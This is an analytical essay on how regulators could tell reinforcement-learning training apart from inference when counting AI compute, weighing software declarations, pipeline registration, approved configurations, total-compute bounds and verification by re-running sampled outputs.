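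The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of GPUs, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average percentage of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples, which are ordinary training runs. In an RL run, the rollout servers may achieve far less because memory bandwidth limits decoding.

INTELLECT-3's RL stage used 16 machines for training and 44 for generating rollouts. If the training machines reached 50 per cent of their peak speed and the rollout machines only 10 per cent (both figures are assumptions), rollouts would account for about 35 per cent of the operations. Applying 50 per cent to all 60 machines would raise the estimated rollout share to 73 per cent and make the estimated total about 2.4 times too high.

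Under the guidelines, an operation on eight-bit numbers counts as much as one on sixteen-bit numbers, so using lower precision to make rollouts cheaper doesn't reduce the count.

The method works only if the developer knows which machines to include. When another company runs the rollout servers, as Fireworks AI did for Cursor, the developer needs to get that company's figures or count the generated tokens itself.

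### Where a declaration of software comes in

The AI Act and SB 53 depend on a number that the developer calculates, while the BIS statement depends on what a supplier knows about a customer's purpose. None of the three classifies a job by the software its operator declares, and no other rule in force appears to do so.

Declared software could still help check that number under the AI Act. Developers have to keep technical documentation of the training process and the computing resources they used, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask to see it. The Commission also expects them to record the assumptions behind their compute estimates. If the documentation mentioned veRL and vLLM but the estimate was exactly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the developer had probably left out the rollouts. The AI Office could then ask for the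 number of tokens generated, without having to decide whether vLLM is training software.

Software might also contribute to what a supplier "knows" under the BIS statement, which warns suppliers that they can't escape the licence requirement by choosing not to find out about a customer's plans. A cloud company that noticed an RL framework in a customer's job would have some reason to think the customer was training a model. But the framework wouldn't show whether the model was for military intelligence, and the statement doesn't mention software as a sign of either.

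Companies already categorise their own jobs for practical reasons, such as organising a cluster. NVIDIA Run:ai, a system for sharing GPUs among many users, gives each type of workload a default category, which administrators can change. These categories would be weak evidence for a regulator because they reflect how someone submitted the job and what an administrator chose. A user could honestly submit a rollout server as an inference workload, and it would get the inference category even though it is part of a training run.

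*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and co-authors, would give declarations a more formal role by having a cloud provider check them against its own automatic classification and follow up on any mismatch. The proposal distinguishes between training a model, enhancing an existing one, and deploying one to users.

An enhancement category helps because RL post-training clearly belongs there and would be awkward to place if training and deployment were the only choices. A colocated RL job would be fairly easy to handle, since the customer would declare enhancement and the provider would see the job alternate between two very different patterns of activity.

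A separate rollout server is much harder to check. If the customer honestly declares it as enhancement, an automatic classifier may label it deployment, and the provider will follow up. If the customer falsely declares deployment, the declaration matches the classifier's result and the provider has no reason to ask, so the check would flag only the honest customer.

A customer may honestly declare deployment even when its servers are supporting training. Fireworks AI ran servers that answered requests from Cursor's RL system, and it could reasonably describe that work as serving a model to a client. If Fireworks rented its GPUs from a cloud provider, the company best placed to correct the category would be Cursor, which was doing the training but was not the provider's customer.

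## Rules that do not depend on the software named

A rule that sorts jobs by the names of their software makes two kinds of error. It treats rollout servers as inference, because vLLM may be the only revealing package they load. It can also flag ordinary inference services as training, because vLLM depends on PyTorch, which includes optimizers. Changing the list of suspect packages mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. In the earlier example of a data centre with 1,000 jobs, a rule that looks for veRL would miss most of the training jobs, while one that looks for PyTorch would flag all 1,000 jobs, whether or not they were training.

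Rollout servers and public services use the same packages but differ in how they operate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares them. In a public service, users decide when requests arrive, and the model usually stays fixed across many requests. In RL, the trainer launches the requests, draws the same tasks repeatedly and keeps changing the model. A rule could use differences like these to classify jobs, or it could avoid classifying them.

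### A cluster with a day shift and a night shift

Suppose a company has declared a cluster of 1,000 H100s as inference. For sixteen hours a day, the servers use vLLM to answer users. For the other eight, they generate rollouts for the next version of the model, while 150 GPUs in another data centre compute the gradients and send back new weights after every step. The company made the declaration honestly, when the cluster only served users, and the software hasn't changed since.

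The model has 100 billion active parameters, and each serving GPU generates 500 tokens per second on average. Together, the serving GPUs generate 14.4 billion tokens in a night, which takes about 2.9 × 10^21 operations. The trainer uses a quarter of those tokens and discards the rest, and its updates take about 2.2 × 10^21 operations.

These numbers are invented, but the arrangement is realistic. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts on serving GPUs. Many AI organisations have separate teams for RL and serving, but the teams often work on the same inference engine, so it is natural to borrow serving GPUs when demand for rollouts rises.

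The company's declaration would pass under a rule based on software names, since the cluster runs vLLM day and night. Of the 1,150 GPUs in the RL run, 1,000 would count as inference.

### Defining training by its effect

A rule could instead classify a job by whether its computations or outputs change any weights. The day shift would then be inference and the night shift training, and replacing vLLM with another engine would not change either classification.

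To apply this rule, an inspector needs to know where a job's outputs went, which may be easier to trace from the trained model than from the server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's AI projects. Developers would declare the data and code behind a model, and for synthetic data they could provide the program that generated it. The same approach, applied to rollouts, would let an inspector trace the trainer's data back to the servers. This should take only modest extra work for RL, because many frameworks already record which version of the weights generated each answer. It would take more for a company that collects training data from many products.

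A company may train on saved conversations months later, and the inference that produced them would then count as training in retrospect. If a rule covers a model's total compute, the company can add the earlier operations when it uses the data. That doesn't work for a rule that requires permission before a job starts, because the inference has already run.

The definition would also cover small adapters and draft models, so the rule would need a minimum size or a list of exceptions.

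### Declaring the whole pipeline

Under a pipeline rule, the developer would register an RL run and list every job that belongs to it, with the machines each job uses and the times it runs. The 1,000 GPUs used for the run at night would carry the same identifier as the 150-GPU trainer. A regulator would see one run that takes about 5 × 10^21 operations a night, instead of a small training job and a large service that appears unrelated.

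The list may need more than two entries. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run in which a small group of machines did the training and a larger group generated the rollouts. The software that scored the answers could run on another cluster that the trainer's machines contacted over HTTP.

Declaring the parts together also lets an inspector compare them. If the trainer's log shows that it received 14.4 billion tokens in a night, the listed servers' logs should add up to about the same number. If they total only 5 billion, the list is probably missing some servers. The times of weight updates should also match in the trainer's and servers' logs.

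Most of the burden is organisational. Rollout servers join and leave during a run, so somebody has to keep the list of servers current. When one company trains the model and another generates the rollouts, as Cursor and Fireworks AI did, they have to disclose their business relationship and agree on who reports what.

The approach depends on someone declaring the link, because it isn't visible from the servers. Whoever runs the trainer should be mainly responsible for declaring it, since they have to know where the trainer's data comes from.

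### Approving exact configurations

A regulator could also approve complete inference set-ups, each with a specific engine version, settings and model weights, and weight updates switched off. A job that matched an approved set-up would count as inference, and any other job would need an explanation.

Several proposals contain parts of this idea. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines an international limit on training compute that would not restrict inference on existing models. If catastrophically dangerous models appeared, inference would need monitoring too, possibly by verifying that chips run only approved models. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would similarly check that permitted medium-scale training runs use only approved methods.

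Baker and colleagues discuss hardware enforcement through secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. They doubt that the security features of current AI chips could stop a determined state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A domestic regulator dealing with mostly cooperative companies could inspect configurations instead, which would be far cheaper.

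But inspection would have to keep up with software updates. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used vLLM 0.11.2 in some tests, and the engine reached version 0.21.0 during 2026. On A100 GPUs, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed a model's internal results by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A regulator would have to test each release to learn whether it changes a model's results. In the meantime, an operator might have to keep running an old version with a known security flaw.

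Routine model replacement is an even bigger problem. With updates switched off, a company would have to restart its engines to deploy a new model, and it would need a new approval for each new set of weights. A service that continuously trains its draft model could never qualify.

In the example, the day shift would qualify as long as the model stayed the same. The night shift wouldn't, because at INTELLECT-3's pace of about 25 minutes per step, the servers would receive around nineteen new versions a night. The company would need a separate approval for the night shift, and would correct its original declaration by applying for it. But if the company spent its nights generating synthetic data with the daytime model, both shifts would have the same approved configuration, because approval can establish that a server's weights are fixed but not what its answers are used for.

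### Counting all compute

The simplest rule wouldn't classify jobs at all. An H100 can do about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, so the cluster can do at most

1,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10^22 operations per day.

It can't have contributed more than that to any model, whatever software it ran. At that rate, it would take 116 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than three years to reach California's 10^26. Those thresholds apply to models, so a developer would also have to count compute used on the model elsewhere, including for pre-training.

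This method needs only the number and type of chips and how long the company had them, so the company doesn't have to disclose prompts, weights or software. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a limit on the computing power one actor may own. A verifier would have to look for undeclared clusters, but wouldn't need to check how anyone used the declared ones.

But the upper bound can be far too high. The night's rollouts take only one-thirtieth of the operations the cluster could perform in a day. For large services, even an exact count of operations would be a misleading sign of training. Cankaya cites a figure of about two trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, and estimates that processing a day's tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, ordinary traffic would reach 10^25 operations in about 25 days without any training.

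Counting everything is therefore a good way for a small developer to show that it is below a threshold, but it is weak evidence that a large developer is above one.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking agreements between rival states, objects that totals can't show whether a company deployed only approved models or whether it used them for prohibited purposes. This is a serious problem for rules about deployment, but it matters less for a threshold on training compute, because the threshold applies to a total.

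### Re-running a sample of the work

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification treats "I'm only using these chips for inference" as a claim that states would need to check. Baker and colleagues propose doing this partly by repeating some of the declared work, as do Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For an inference cluster, the check could go as follows:

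1. The operator declares the model and software, and keeps a log of prompts and answers.
2. An inspector later picks some of the answers at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust runs the declared weights on the same prompts and compares the results.
4. The inspector works out how many GPU-hours the declared work should have taken and compares this with the total available.

As the last step, Scher and Thiergart would have the data centre show that too few unverified GPU-hours remain for a violation. This matters because the cluster could have done undeclared work even if matching answers show that the declared work was real.

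Suppose the company in the example has declared a single fixed model. Answers from the day shift match it, but RL has changed the weights behind those from the night. If a third of the logged answers come from the night, ten random picks will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (2/3)^10 = 98 per cent.

If the log covers only the day shift, the fourth step shows that the log is incomplete, because the day's answers account for only 16,000 of the 24,000 GPU-hours.

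Detecting smaller discrepancies takes larger samples. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 samples would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Re-running those samples, at 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, less than 0.05 per cent of what the example cluster does in a day. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the logs would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference.

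Trust and privacy are bigger obstacles. The inspector's computer has to hold the company's weights and its customers' prompts without leaking either. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Some AI companies also promise not to keep certain customers' data, which conflicts with keeping a log.

Accounting for GPU-hours can produce false alarms too. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their maximum arithmetic rate. The 16,000 GPU-hour figure assumes 10 per cent. If the inspector assumed 20 per cent, the day shift would account for only 8,000, and the company would seem to have twice as many missing hours as it really does.

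### Whether reproducible inference makes re-running easier

Repeating a prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though the software always picked the most probable token.

Their own method tolerates small differences. To pick a token at random, vLLM adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. If the operator and the inspector start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers. The inspector then measures how far the operator's token scores below the one the inspector's copy would have picked. The gap is zero when the two agree. An average gap too large for rounding errors to explain suggests a different model or different settings.

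Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a version of the model compressed to four bits, but 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. With one mixture-of-experts model, a small change in the randomness setting was hard to detect when the honest runs used different types of GPU.

Fingerprints of a model's internal results, like those INTELLECT-2's contributors recorded, can work with only a few tokens. But according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), they confirm only that a text is consistent with the model, not that the model wrote it.

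Deterministic kernels would make the comparison much simpler because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an inspector on fixed hardware could run the model once and check for exact equality. Developers have built such kernels partly for RL. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two separate training runs with identical curves. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists RL among the uses of its version, which is still partly under development. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Cankaya puts the throughput loss from an early set of these kernels at about 20 per cent, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for kernels that give bitwise identical results in training and inference.

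Special kernels aren't always needed to reproduce results exactly. Cankaya did it with unmodified vLLM, except for a few compressed models whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order. An inspector needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the operator split the model among GPUs, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya also built a program that predicts a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, and it matched four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit in tests on parts of a small Qwen model. With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, the operator doesn't have to record it, but the outputs no longer reveal how many requests the GPU was handling, which an inspector might want to know.

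The work on RL probably helps inspectors in two further ways, although this is an inference that the studies of re-running did not test. First, it could make checks faster. A system like Unimatch gives identical results even when two engines divide the model differently. An inspector using such a system could check each answer in one fast pass over the finished text, on fewer GPUs than the operator used, and still require an exact match.

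The other benefit is sensitivity to small weight changes. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary mismatch can be nearly as large as the effect of one optimizer step. A check loose enough to allow for that much noise might also miss a single step of RL, whereas an exact check of the model's probabilities or internal results should usually detect it. The advantage would be smaller if the inspector used the operator's own engine, which would reduce the noise, or if the weights had changed over a whole night of training.

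These benefits require exact kernels, which most production systems don't use. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use different engines and GPUs.

Re-running is also harder for the trainer than for the servers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that audits both fine-tuning and inference by recomputing selected blocks of the work. But Baker and colleagues recommend putting the training data in a verifiably random order as one defence against false training records. RL generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

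Even an exact match doesn't show what an answer was for. If the company declared all nineteen of the night's versions, every rollout would match, and the inspector would have confirmed everything in the declaration except the claim that the work was inference. Re-running therefore works best alongside a rule based on where the outputs went or which trainer the servers belong to.

### What software declarations can still do

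A software declaration is useful if an inspector treats it as a set of claims to test. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes this approach to the operator's records. The operator supplies an untrusted list of what the servers were doing, and inspectors check random samples of it against evidence from the data centre's network.

For the example cluster, "inference, using vLLM" is too vague to test. A better declaration would give the vLLM version, the model that served users during the day, the model versions that generated rollouts at night, and the RL run that received those rollouts. An inspector could test each of these claims without deciding whether vLLM is training software.

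| Declared fact | Possible test | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Engine version, GPU type and layout | Repeat some answers exactly with the same set-up | The operator used different software or hardware, or the log is incomplete |
| One fixed model | Repeat answers from different times of day on the declared weights | The operator released a new model, or the servers were part of an RL run |
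| Weight updates switched off | Compare the engine's start-up settings with the declaration | The servers support RL, or the operator replaces models without restarting |
| Trainer and rollout servers in one RL run | Compare the tokens generated with the tokens received | The declaration leaves out some servers |

The declaration also has to cover everything the cluster normally does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a GPU's electric current with recordings of its declared work and found that incomplete recordings could either set off almost constant alarms or make the monitor miss training.
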